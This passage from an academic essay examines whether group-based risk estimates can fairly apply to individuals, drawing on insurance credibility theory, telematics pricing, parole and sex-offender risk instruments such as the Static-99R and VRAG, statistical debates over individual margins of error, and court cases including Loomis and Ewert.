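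This is encouraging, but it is evidence that the estimates are stable, not that they fit each person. All the models were trained on the same records and 43 features. They could agree about a prisoner because none of them was given the information that would have set him apart, as with the star and nick models on coins with both marks.

When the models still disagree, Singh and Castillo recommend giving each prisoner the lowest risk level that any of them assigns, much as Roth and colleagues suggested for Kasey. They find this effective at removing arbitrariness, but the rule can only lower people's risk levels compared with using any one model alone. It therefore can't identify more reoffenders than that model would, and may identify fewer. An outside audit had already criticized the existing version of RisCanvi for its high false negative rate.

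Others want developers to disclose the disagreement. Frohnapfel (2026) argues in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that doing so could help companies comply with the accuracy rules in the European Union's AI Act. Frohnapfel proposes measuring how often equally good models conflict over each case, so that whoever makes the decision can see which people are affected. For example, a judge would know that Emily's estimate was 0.70 under one acceptable model and 0.55 under another, and could take the uncertainty into account.

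## Whether a prediction can rest on one person's own record

The proposal that group-based estimates need extra fairness constraints assumes that some estimates use no data about other people. Viganò and colleagues illustrate the difference with two ways to price a driver's insurance. An insurer could train one model only on the driver's own history, such as the accidents she caused, and another on the records of many drivers, some of whom share her age or sex.

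### Schauer's objection

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts that predictions from a person's own record can be clearly separated from predictions based on group data. As Viganò and colleagues present his objection, evidence about an individual supports a prediction only when combined with generalizations. A driver's three accidents are a reason to expect a fourth only if past accidents tend to predict future ones, and insurers know this from observing drivers in general.

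Viganò and colleagues reply that we can generalize about a person's future either from similar people or from her own past, as with repeated tosses of one coin. The second kind of generalization doesn't involve anyone else. If a friend has been late to most appointments, we expect him to be late again without checking how punctual other people are.

This shows that someone can do the calculation without other people's data, but they may not have reason to trust the result. Counting a coin's past tosses works because the coin stays the same, but people change. Nobody can tell from five years of a driver's accidents how much a baby, a night job or failing eyesight will affect her driving. We know that mostly from other people who have been through these changes.

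Someone also has to decide which part of her past to count. Suppose she had two accidents in her first two years of driving and none in the eight years since. Her rate is 0.2 accidents a year over all ten years and zero over the last eight. Her record doesn't determine which rate to use, so the reference class problem remains even when all the data come from one person.

Some of the evidence that Viganò and colleagues count as individual depends more directly on other people. They think that a stable job or having children to support, for example, can inform a guess about someone without comparison to other people's outcomes. But a stable job is a reason to expect a woman to repay a loan only if people with stable jobs usually repay. A lender might reason instead that a salary makes the payments affordable, but that is also a generalization about borrowers.

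### How actuaries weigh a driver's own record

Insurers have long combined the two kinds of data. *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (2025), which concerns machine learning for insurance, traces the standard method to papers by Hans Bühlmann in 1967 and by Bühlmann and Erwin Straub in 1970. The method is called credibility theory. *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (2026) applies it to group life insurance and mentions its use in the bonus systems that reward careful drivers. The estimate is a weighted average:

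estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × class rate

The weight Z lies between 0 and 1. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), a textbook for actuaries, gives it as

Z = n/(n + K)

where n is the number of observations, such as years of driving, and K is the expected variance within one person's record divided by the variance between people's true rates. The first variance measures how much a driver's results change from year to year through luck. The second measures how much drivers differ in their underlying risk. An own record therefore gets more weight when it is long, when luck plays a small part and when drivers differ a lot.

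Suppose a class of drivers averages 0.10 accidents a year, nobody has more than one a year, and the drivers' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance between drivers is 0.05² = 0.0025. The yearly accident count of a driver with a true rate of p has a variance of p(1 − p), which averages 0.10 − (0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.0875 across the class. K is therefore 0.0875/0.0025 = 35.

| Driver's record | Z | Own rate | Estimate |
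|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | none | 0.10 |
| 5 years, no accidents | 0.125 | 0 | 0.0875 |
| 5 years, 2 accidents | 0.125 | 0.40 | 0.1375 |
| 35 years, 2 accidents | 0.5 | 0.057 | 0.079 |

The result is the same as if every driver started with 35 imaginary years on the road and 3.5 accidents, and then added her own record. A woman who starts driving at 18 will be 53 before her own record counts for as much as the class rate. With a thousand observations, Z would be about 0.97. No driver has a record that long, but a coin can be tossed that many times, and the textbook applies the same formula to a coin toss. Z approaches 1 as the record grows but never reaches it.

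An insurer that used only the driver's own record would estimate her risk much less accurately. With five years of data, the accident rate in her own record typically differs from her true rate by about 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the class rate and slightly less for the blend. Her own record becomes more accurate than the class rate only after 35 years. If she had no accidents in the first five years, the insurer would have to conclude that she has no chance of one and should pay nothing.

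### Where the weight comes from

A prediction about a driver still depends on the class, however long the driver's record, because K partly reflects how much drivers differ from one another, and nobody can learn that from one driver. The textbook's formula for estimating this variance divides by the number of policyholders minus one, so it is undefined for a single policyholder.

The textbook's simplest example has two policyholders. Over three years, A has 0, 1 and 0 claims, and B has 2, 1 and 2. The calculation gives A's own record a weight of Z = 7/8 and estimates 0.42 claims a year for A, although A's own rate is 0.33. B's record affects both the average that A's estimate moves toward and how far it moves. In another example, the two policyholders' claims vary so much from year to year that the estimated variance between them is negative, and the method can't produce a weight.

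The next table shows how much five clean years change a driver's risk estimate if the average rate stays at 0.10 but drivers vary more or less than in the first example.

| Standard deviation between drivers | K | Z after 5 years | Estimate after 5 clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 224 | 0.02 | 0.098 |
| 0.05 | 35 | 0.125 | 0.0875 |
| 0.10 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.062 |

The driver's own record is the same in every row. If all drivers had the same true rate, Z would be zero, and her record would not affect her premium. I take this to be a numerical form of Schauer's point that what her conduct shows about her depends on how much people vary. The same holds for coins. For the mint's unmarked 0.9 and 0.3 coins, K is only about 1.7, so a coin's first five tosses get a weight of 0.75.

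Insurers also have to decide whose histories are reliable. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (2026) criticizes the standard model for using the same K, the constant that helps set how much weight a customer's own record gets, for every business customer, however well that customer's past predicts its future. It adds that if the risk has changed, old claims can pull the estimate toward an outdated level. Experienced practitioners often make adjustments by hand, such as giving older years less weight.

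Even whether a claim raises or lowers the premium depends on the model. Insurers want a worse record to lead to a higher premium. *Can a small additional claim lower the premium?* (2026) notes that researchers hadn't systematically studied this requirement for models that estimate the number and size of claims together. In such a model, one more small claim raises the expected number of claims but can lower their expected size.

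### Where a fairness constraint would begin

Viganò and colleagues' definition makes every credibility estimate group-based, because Z, the weight given to the person's own record, never reaches 1. The individual-based category would then contain only estimates that ignore the class rate, which an insurer has little reason to use. Viganò and colleagues could accept this, since they already describe individual-based practices as the exception, but a driver with a forty-year record would then fall under the same constraint as someone who passed her test last week.

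A threshold would avoid that result, but whether fairness required equalized odds for a woman's premium would then depend on how varied the insurer's other customers were, which is hard to justify morally. If the constraint stopped applying at Z = 0.5, it would stop after 35 years for the drivers in the first example. That would fall to 8 years if drivers differed more, as in the last row of the table above, and rise to 224 years if they differed as little as in the first row.

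The wrong of using other people's data may shrink as Z grows, and a difference of degree can matter morally even without a sharp boundary. But Viganò and colleagues suggest that a statistical criterion might be *necessary* for fair group-based predictions, and a necessary condition doesn't come in degrees. They could allow larger gaps in error rates as estimates relied more on people's own records, but they don't propose this.

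Equalized odds can also discourage an insurer from using people's own records at all. Suppose men and women have the same spread of true accident rates, as in the first example, but the men have all driven for five years and the women are just starting. The insurer flags anyone with an estimate above 0.12. Every woman's estimate is 0.10, so the insurer flags none of them. It flags the men who have had at least two accidents.

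If the true rates follow a beta distribution, which the textbook uses for the coin toss, the insurer's false positive rate (the share it flags among people who have no accident the next year) is about 9% for men and zero for women. The false negative rate is 87% for men and 100% for women, yet the estimates are calibrated for both sexes. The insurer could satisfy equalized odds by discarding the men's records and giving everyone an estimate of 0.10, but it would then be judging everyone only by other people's records, which is the practice equalized odds was supposed to make up for.

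### Patterns across people and within one person

Psychologists face a similar problem when they apply group results to individuals. In a group of typists, the faster ones make fewer mistakes, because experienced typists are both quicker and more accurate. But any one typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up.

The missing condition is called ergodicity, a term from physics. *When Average Isn't Good Enough* credits the psychologist Peter Molenaar with first connecting it to this problem, in a 2004 paper. A process is ergodic if the statistics of many cases at one time match those of one case over a long time. For people, this requires everyone to follow the same process, with an average and variance that stay constant over time. Under these conditions, tossing a thousand coins once is as informative as tossing one coin a thousand times. Drivers don't meet these conditions if their true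 rates differ.

In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) measured how much the two kinds of pattern differ. They reanalyzed six datasets from the United States and the Netherlands, in which researchers had repeatedly measured each person's moods, symptoms or heart rate. For one dataset, 78 people, 43 of whom had an anxiety disorder or depression, answered questions on their phones four times a day for 30 days.

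Such data form a grid, with a column for each person and a row for each occasion. A correlation within a column shows how two variables vary together in one person over time, while a correlation within a row shows how they vary together across people at one moment. The table gives the averages for some of the nine comparisons, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Correlation between | Across people | Within one person |
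|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 (0.07) | 0.47 (0.23) |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 (0.08) | 0.40 (0.22) |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 (0.11) | 0.23 (0.23) |
| Energetic positive and negative feelings | −0.43 (0.08) | −0.39 (0.22) |

Fisher and colleagues counted four of the nine comparisons in which the averages agreed. The correlations within people were between 2.09 and 4 times as spread out as those across people. The within-person correlation between depressed mood and worry ranged from −0.11 in one person to 0.89 in another.

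Some difference in spread was to be expected, because every row contains the same people at a different moment, so the correlations across people were bound to resemble one another. Still, individuals differ too much for noise to explain. With about 130 answers per person, chance alone would give the correlations in the table's first row a standard deviation of roughly 0.07, but the actual figure is 0.23. It hardly changed when the researchers removed the carryover from one answer to the next.

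People with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average, but *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* describes a study that followed 30 people and found that the relationship between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person.

Some psychologists draw a much stronger conclusion. *Statistics is not measurement* argues that, because people vary and develop, we can't learn about variation within one person from differences between people. This goes too far, at least for risk estimates. The drivers in the earlier example aren't ergodic, yet the class rate was a far better guide to one driver's risk than five years of her own record.

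The main thing that fails to carry over is advice about change. An employer who wants accurate typing can sensibly hire a fast typist, but would be wrong to tell a slow one to speed up. Likewise, a court might correctly estimate that unemployed defendants reoffend more often, but have no evidence that a job would make a particular defendant less likely to reoffend.

### Own driving, other people's accidents

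Telematics insurance seems to come closest to pricing each driver as an individual. A device or phone records how she drives, and the insurer uses the record to adjust her premium. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022) describes systems that continuously collect a vehicle's position, speed and acceleration. Insurers present the premium as based on individual behavior rather than demographics. A 2011 European ruling against using sex to set insurance prices encouraged such products, since young women could no longer get a lower price for being women but could still show that they drove well.

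But a record of speeds and braking doesn't contain an accident rate. Most drivers have no accident while the device is running, so their own data can't show how much hard braking adds to their risk. The insurer has to learn this from other drivers, including some who crashed. Suppose drivers who often brake hard average 0.14 accidents a year and other drivers average 0.08. A woman who often brakes hard gets an estimate of 0.14, even if she has never had an accident and brakes hard only because children run into the road on her route.

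So there are two separate questions about whose data an estimate uses.

| Method | Facts about the driver | Accidents that show what those facts mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for her age | Her age | Other drivers' |
| Telematics | Her braking and speed | Other drivers' |
| Credibility estimate | Her accidents | Hers and other drivers' |
| Own record alone | Her accidents | Hers |

Under the definitions in *People are not coins*, telematics pricing is group-based, just like pricing by age. Many drivers would feel that telematics treats them much more as individuals, because they can control how they brake. COMPAS also combines facts about the defendant, such as his prior arrests, with other people's outcomes. A complaint about being judged by other people's records could therefore be about the facts used to describe the person or the outcomes used to estimate the risk, and very few predictions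 use only the person's own data for both.

We know only from statistics about many people that habits such as diet, drug use and sports affect life expectancy. The legal opinion in the 2011 European case overlooks this. In the passage that Barry and Charpentier quote, it objects to using sex because life expectancy also depends on these individual habits.

Telematics also raises the typists' problem. A customer who learns to brake gently will get a lower premium, but the pattern across drivers doesn't establish that her own risk has fallen, since she might just be stopping later. Barry and Charpentier also caution that studies at the time they wrote had found little change in insurers' pricing models and few new products beyond pilot projects.

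### Premiums that match risk

Telematics is meant to make each driver pay for their own risk, which economists and insurers call actuarial fairness. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes a paper Baumann wrote with Michele Loi, who also co-wrote *People are not coins*. That paper defines an actuarially fair premium as one equal to the person's expected claims. If a driver can expect 0.08 accidents a year and each costs $5,000, her actuarially fair premium is $400, before the insurer's expenses and profit.

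Nobody can check this for one person, because the insurer sees her actual claims but not her expected claims. Drivers with true rates of 0.08 and 0.20 both have no accidents in most years. In the credibility example, the total variance in yearly accidents is 0.09, and differences between drivers account for 0.0025 of it, or less than 3%. The rest is luck, which would remain even if the insurer knew every driver's true rate.

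To measure a rate of about 0.10 to within one percentage point, an insurer would need to watch the driver for roughly 3,500 years, and she would have to drive the same way throughout. It could instead watch 3,500 drivers for one year, but Baumann and Loi note that it would then face the reference class problem. They add that a past accident raises a driver's premium only because it indicates a higher risk of future accidents.

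They therefore propose a test for groups. Among people who pay the same premium, average claims should be equal across comparison groups. This is the weaker version of calibration, since claims needn't equal the premium. If men and women both pay $800 but the men's expected claims are twice as high, the men get twice as much insurance for the same money, so the premiums fail the test. Premiums that fail aren't actuarially fair, but those that pass may still be unfair to individuals, because overcharges and undercharges within a group can cancel out.

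Baumann and Loi tried the test on 678,013 French car insurance policies, with a claim rate of just over 10% a year. They fitted a standard pricing model to 80% of the policies, using facts such as the driver's age, the car's power and the region, but not the car's age. On the rest, the model overcharged owners of cars less than ten years old relative to owners of older cars. Adding the car's age to the model removed the systematic difference and made the predictions slightly more accurate. The improvement came from dividing drivers into better classes and required no more information about their own pasts.

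They reject equalized odds for private insurance. Applied to premiums, it would require that men and women who turn out to have the same claims pay the same on average. But people with the same claims can have had very different risks, and the purpose of insurance is to share costs between the lucky and the unlucky.

Insurance premiums are a clear example of group-based estimates. Loi helped suggest equalized odds for such estimates in 2022, but later helped argue for a form of calibration for premiums. The two papers are consistent, because the earlier one left open which criterion was right and the later one covers only private insurance in which low-risk customers don't have to subsidize high-risk ones. But the later argument relies on the purpose of a premium, and would work equally well if the insurer had set every premium from the customer's own record.

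## Whether a group rate applies to a one-off outcome for one person

A driver's record grows every year, but a parole board sees only once what a prisoner does after a particular release, and only after it has decided. Boards and courts therefore often use an actuarial instrument, a fixed rule that turns a person's recorded traits into a risk figure based on past cases. Forensic psychologists and statisticians have argued for years about whether such a figure means anything for one person.

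### From parole tables to the Static-99R

The first instruments were simple tables. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen (2021) traces them to Chicago in 1933, where the sociologist Ernest Burgess sorted prisoners into nine rough cohorts by marital status, work history, earlier arrests and misconduct in prison. A parole board could then look up how often the police had rearrested past members of a prisoner's cohort.

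Later instruments used static facts, which never change, such as age at first arrest. Newer ones add dynamic facts, such as employment and current drug use, so a person's score can fall as his life improves. The most recent tools use machine learning to search large databases for patterns, some of which may hold only in those databases. But as Jorgensen points out, all of them report how often an outcome occurred among similar people in the records.

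The Static-99R estimates the risk that a man will commit another sexual offense. An assessor can score it by hand by adding up the points for ten items, using the *Revised Static-99 Coding Form* (2010) or the similar *Static-99R Coding Form*.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age at release | 1 if under 35; 0 if 35 to 39; −1 if 40 to 59; −3 if 60 or older |
| Never lived with a lover for two years | 1 |
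| Nonsexual violence in the current case | 1 |
| Earlier nonsexual violence | 1 |
| Earlier sex offenses | 0 to 3, depending on the number of charges or convictions |
| Four or more earlier sentencing dates | 1 |
| Any conviction for a noncontact sex offense | 1 |
| Any unrelated victim | 1 |
| Any victim who was a stranger | 1 |
| Any male victim | 1 |

Scores from −3 to 1 count as low risk, 2 and 3 as moderate-low, 4 and 5 as moderate-high, and 6 or more as high. Suppose a man has one earlier conviction for a sex offense and four earlier sentencing dates, and his victims include a male stranger. He gets one point for the conviction, one for the sentencing dates, and three for the victim, who was unrelated, a stranger and male. If only his age changes that score, leaving prison at 59 subtracts one point, for a total of 4, or moderate-high. Leaving at 60 subtracts three points, for a total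 of 2, or moderate-low.

Helmus, Thornton and colleagues (2011) explain in *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* why age counts for so much. Developers had built risk scales for sex offenders from samples whose average age was well under 50. Because people commit fewer crimes as they age, the scales overestimated the risk of older men. The researchers corrected this by revising the points for age, so a 60-year-old's score now depends on how other older men behaved.

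A Static-99R score isn't a probability. Public Safety Canada's *Static-99R Coding Rules* cover only the scoring and refer assessors to a separate, periodically updated handbook for the risk figures. A man's estimated risk can therefore change while his score stays the same. Risk labels vary too. *Sex Offender Risk Assessment Methodology*, an Oregon rule in force in 2021, counts every score up to 3 as low risk, while the standard form counts a 3 as moderate-low.

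Some people fall outside the reference class. According to the California Megan's Law Website, the test doesn't apply to someone arrested for a nonsexual crime after more than ten years at liberty without a sexual offense or any other serious or violent offense.

### A margin of error for one person

In 2007, Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that violence risk instruments are nearly useless for individuals. Imrey and Dawid (2015) set out this argument in detail and reject it in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*.

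One of the instruments was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which sorts violent offenders into nine categories. Of 116 people in category 5, 35% committed another violent act during the follow-up. To find the margin of error, Hart and his co-authors used a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If a share θ of n people have the outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

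[θ + z²/2n ± z√(θ(1 − θ)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. With θ = 0.35 and n = 116, the interval runs from 0.27 to 0.44. This is a standard use of the formula. The three then set n to 1, on the grounds that a court is judging one person, and kept θ at 0.35:

(0.35 + 1.92 ± 1.96√(0.2275 + 0.9604)) / 4.84 = (2.27 ± 2.14) / 4.84

This gives an interval from 0.03 to 0.91. They found a rate of 0.36 for one score on the original Static-99, and that rate gives the same interval to two decimal places. They concluded that for individuals the margins were "so high as to render the test results virtually meaningless."

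Many clinicians were persuaded. The psychiatrist Douglas Mossman cites two authors who advised forensic professionals to stop reporting estimates of individual risk.

The calculation has a basic flaw, because n in Wilson's formula is the number of people whose outcomes someone has counted. The next table shows how the interval for a rate of 0.35 changes with n.

| People in the sample | 95% interval |
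|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 0.91 |
| 116 | 0.27 to 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 to 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 0.347 to 0.353 |

Setting n to 1 ignores the outcomes of the other 115 people. It also describes an impossible sample, since one person either reoffends or doesn't and can't produce a rate of 0.35. The result hardly depends on the evidence, because with n = 1 the interval is between 79 and 89 percentage points wide for every possible rate. An instrument based on a million cases would look as imprecise as one based on a hundred.

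The formula isn't reliable even with a real sample of one. It gives a 95% interval of 0 to 0.79 if the person doesn't reoffend and 0.21 to 1 if he does. If the true risk is 0.20, the second interval misses it, so, as Imrey and Dawid note, the intervals contain the true risk only 80% of the time instead of 95%.

Hart and his co-authors illustrated their method with a card game in which the player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. The chance of winning is 39/52, or exactly 0.75, but for a single deal their method gives an interval from 0.12 to 0.99. They took this to mean that the player can't be confident of winning. That is true, but it is because a quarter of the cards are diamonds, not because the chance is uncertain.

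More data reduces uncertainty about a rate but not uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome. A 95% prediction interval for whether someone will reoffend has to include both "yes" and "no" unless the risk is below 5% or above 95%. An instrument that correctly sorted people into those with a 10% risk and those with a 90% risk would be very useful to a court, even though the prediction interval would be the same for a person in either group.

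Hart and his co-authors also objected to the group rates because the VRAG's confidence intervals overlapped so much that only three of its nine categories seemed distinct. Imrey and Dawid reply that this treats each category in isolation, even though the rates rise steadily from one to the next. When they fitted a single curve to all nine categories, the same test distinguished five levels of risk instead of three. For the Static-99, it distinguished four instead of two.

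### Deciding with a group rate

Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, argue that courts need risk estimates to make choices, and can make those choices without knowing who will reoffend. Suppose a court detains people whose risk is above 0.5. The interval for VRAG category 5 runs from 0.27 to 0.44, so the court would release someone in that category wherever in the interval the true rate lay. If the threshold were 0.3, the true rate might be on either side of it, and knowing the rate might change the court's choice. But going by the best estimate, 0.35, would still be a sensible policy.

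They also ask what "individual risk" could mean if all anyone knows about a man is his category. They say that if it refers to unknown differences among people in the category, those differences shouldn't affect a rational decision.

This is right about the decision to detain, but unknown differences can still be a reason to investigate further. Suppose a board thinks detaining one person does 0.3 times as much harm as an offense, and so detains anyone whose risk is above 0.3. Detaining 100 people with an average risk of 0.35 does as much harm as 30 offenses and prevents 35. This is true whether they all have a risk of 0.35 or half have 0.1 and half have 0.6. In the second case, a board that could tell the two halves apart would release the lower-risk half, who would commit about five offenses. It would detain the other half, which does as much harm as 15 offenses. The total harm would be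 equal to 20 offenses instead of 30.

In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) partly conceded the statistical point, admitting problems with the method but blaming the instruments' developers for not using models that would allow a better one. They said the criticism didn't affect their conclusion. They argued that a group's interval would apply to each member only if the instrument sorted people perfectly into uniform categories, and that nobody believes it does. In their view, if the margins of error for individuals weren't large, they were unknown or impossible to calculate, and either would be unacceptable in court.

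This argument is better than the one with n = 1. The interval from 0.27 to 0.44 is for the average risk in category 5, and individual members could have risks well outside it. But that doesn't mean developers could have measured those risks with a different model.

### What one outcome per person can't reveal

Imrey and Dawid distinguish an individual risk, which belongs to one person and may differ from everyone else's, from an individualized risk, which is the average for people who share recorded traits. Actuarial instruments produce individualized risks. Estimating how much individual risks vary around these averages requires observing the same people repeatedly.

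Suppose 60% of a very large group reoffend. Everyone in it might have a risk of 0.6, or 60% of its members might be certain to reoffend and the other 40% certain not to. If a researcher picks two people at random, the chance that both reoffend is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 either way. The probability of every other result is also the same under both accounts, for a sample of any size, so observing one outcome per person cannot show which account is true.

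Observing each person five times would easily distinguish fixed outcomes from chance. If everyone's outcome were fixed, each person would have the same result all five times. If everyone had an independent 0.6 chance each time, only about 9% of people (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) would have the same result all five times.

In later papers, Hart's group switched to logistic regression, the method they had said developers should use. Imrey and Dawid found that one of these papers applied a formula meant for continuous measurements, such as weight, to a yes-or-no outcome. Another calculated valid intervals, but for the average risk of people with a given score. Those intervals were wide partly because the study covered only 90 men, and a larger study would narrow them without revealing how much men with the same score differ.

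Extra information about each person can reveal some of the differences. If the people who never reoffend were mostly those with steady jobs, a researcher could use employment to separate the two kinds fairly well. But the same uncertainty would remain within each of these narrower groups.

Researchers can observe some behavior repeatedly. Imrey and Dawid mention a study based on weekly interviews with 132 mentally ill people about events in their lives, including violence. Data like these could show whether people in the same risk category differ in how often they are violent. But nobody can collect such data about a prisoner's conduct after release until the prisoner has been released.

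### Pricing a single penny

Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, argues that a group rate is still useful in a single case. In the paper's example, two sisters bet on whether each penny drawn from a set of jars came from the Denver mint. One sister names a price for a ticket that pays $1 if it did, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell the ticket at that price. To avoid giving her sister an advantage, the first must set the price at her best estimate of the chance that the penny came from Denver.

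The sisters keep a record of the draws, for which Mossman uses the VRAG's figures, with Denver pennies in place of reoffenders. None of the 11 pennies drawn from the first jar came from Denver. To avoid treating Denver pennies as impossible there, one sister, Mary, adds half a penny of each kind to the count, which gives 0.5/12, or a price of about 4 cents. Her price for the fourth jar is 17 cents. Her sister Kathy has heard that the share of Denver pennies either rose steadily or fell steadily from jar to jar, so she uses the results from all nine jars to estimate each one. Kathy would gladly buy Mary's ticket for the fourth jar at 17 cents.

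Both sisters have sensible prices for the next penny without claiming to know where it was minted. Their prices differ because they have different information. Every penny has already been minted somewhere, so its "own" chance of being from Denver is arguably 0 or 1, but this doesn't affect a fair price.

The story also makes the inference easier than it is in court. The cousin mixes the jar and draws a penny blindly, which guarantees that the jar's proportion applies to the next draw. A defendant isn't a random draw from the sample an instrument is based on, and may live in another country decades later. Mossman accepts this, and cites research in which the same score corresponded to different rates of reoffending in different places. He also shares the moral objection to confining people on the principles of rational betting. He claims only that margins of error don't rule out using group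 data.

### Starting from the individual

Dawid has also examined whether the idea of an individual risk makes sense. One approach is to apply a group's frequency to each member. This works for repeated tosses of a coin under the same conditions. It can also work for people who differ, if whoever makes the estimate has no information that distinguishes them. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the names would not change the estimates.

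The reference class problem arises again here because one case can be exchangeable with several sets of others. A student about to take a statistics exam may have failed 10% of his other exams, while 40% of other students fail statistics. Someone who knows only one of these figures can reasonably use it, but someone who knows both has to combine them, and neither figure shows how.

The opposite approach starts with a forecast for each individual and tests the forecasts together. If a forecaster announces the chance of rain every evening, anyone can check whether the forecasts are calibrated over all days. They can also check any subset of days that could have been picked beforehand from the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every such test, their forecasts must become ever closer.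 Multicalibration applies a similar test to a limited collection of groups.

This seems to show that individual probabilities have correct values, but the result has important limits. It holds only in the long run, so a forecaster could change any one day's forecast and still pass. Generally, no method can compute forecasts that will pass whatever the weather does. The correct values also depend on the information used. If only a man's VRAG category is known, the correct forecast for him is the category's rate. Adding his employment record could raise or lower that forecast.

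Dawid concludes that objective individual risk does not exist, though he wouldn't abandon the term. An assessor can decide what odds they would accept on a bet that a prisoner will be violent, and other people can trust that judgment if the assessor's earlier forecasts have matched the outcomes. The law could specify which facts to consider. Using fewer facts would make the forecasts less precise about each person but easier to check.

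### Are coins so different?

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which includes a choice of what to notice and a rule for turning it into a number. When Angelina Jolie said she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, her doctors had presumably classed her as a woman with a particular mutation and looked up the rate for that group. Höltgen thinks casino odds are similar because they depend on the assumption that nobody can observe the roulette wheel closely enough to make better predictions. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that could.

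On this view, even the labels on Hedden's coins depend on a model, because the chance on the label is the best available figure for someone who ignores how the coin is thrown. This weakens the contrast that Viganò and colleagues draw between coins and people, though frequencies are still much more stable for coins than for people.

Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, argues that probability has a numerical value only for events that can recur under similar conditions and whose frequency stabilizes as they recur. Vervoort suggests using "likelihood" instead of "probability" for whether a particular person will do a particular thing. This distinction between repeatable and one-off events gives little support to fairness rules that depend on whose data the predictor used, because it doesn't separate a person's own data from other people's.

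Höltgen also explains why probabilities are useful even if they aren't facts about individuals. Let p be the prediction for each event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Predictions are calibrated on a set of events if

Σp = Σy

so that the predictions add up to the number of events that occur. Someone who releases ten people, five with a score of 0.2 and five with a score of 0.6, should expect four to reoffend. The scores don't show which four.

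The total number of events is enough for planning only if all the events matter equally. Suppose a board expects three minor offenses, which do one unit of harm each, and one serious offense, which does ten. If one minor and three serious offenses occur instead, the board was right about the total of four, but the harm is 31 units rather than the expected 13. Höltgen therefore requires calibration within each set of outcomes that have the same value to the decision-maker. When this holds, choosing the policy with the highest expected value produces the best total value.

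A parole board makes thousands of similar decisions, so its mistakes can come close to averaging out. The prisoner faces too few other events of similar importance for a mistake in his case to average out over his own life. Averaging over many cases is therefore a better reason for the board to rely on the group rate than for the prisoner to accept it.

### Loomis and Ewert

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that a judge's use of his COMPAS risk score violated his right to an individualized sentence because the score came from group data. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required a written warning that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.

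The warning is accurate, in that a score uses facts about the defendant to estimate a rate for a group of similar people. But a judge can't work out from the warning how much weight to give a score, and it applies equally to the judge's own impressions, which also come from experience with other defendants.

The dispute in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) was over which group the data described. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected that nobody had shown that several assessment tools, including the VRAG and the Static-99, were valid for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had breached its legal duty to take reasonable steps to ensure its information was accurate. The service had known of the concern for years and kept using the tools without checking them. The court didn't find that the tools were inaccurate.

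Ewert's complaint is much easier to investigate than Loomis's. Researchers can follow Indigenous prisoners after release and compare their reoffending rate with that of other prisoners who have the same score, but such a study could not show that Ewert's own score was right for him.

### How much the records leave out

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well anyone could predict single events in people's lives. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who published the results in 2020, gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of facts about each child from birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted.

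The organizers scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best models scored only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. Newer methods may predict better from the same records, but they can't recover facts that nobody recorded.

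Predictions can score low on this scale and still be well calibrated. Predicting the overall eviction rate for every family scores 0, but it is perfectly calibrated for the whole sample. As with the two accounts of the group in which 60% reoffend, the outcomes may depend on chance or on differences between families that the records don't capture, so a low score doesn't show that these events are mostly luck.

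### Narayanan's objection to algorithmic fairness

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that the debate about statistical criteria focuses on the wrong thing. An algorithm is one part of an institution, and its statistical properties often have little to do with what happens to people. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, it would still be an open question whether a state may lock people up for crimes they haven't committed.

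Comparisons between groups can also make a useless tool look acceptable. A program that flagged 30% of people at random would satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds, because in every group its false positive rate would be 30% and its false negative rate 70%. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether it predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind a job candidate in a video, one tool gave the candidate a much higher score.

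The choice of threshold matters too, and most fairness criteria don't specify one. Narayanan describes a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing instrument can identify people whose risk is that high. If so, equalizing the error rates of those instruments wouldn't make detention fair.

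How officials use a risk score can matter more than the score itself. After Kentucky introduced risk assessments, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, a disparity that an audit of the instrument's error rates would have missed. Researchers attributed it to the judges, because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did.

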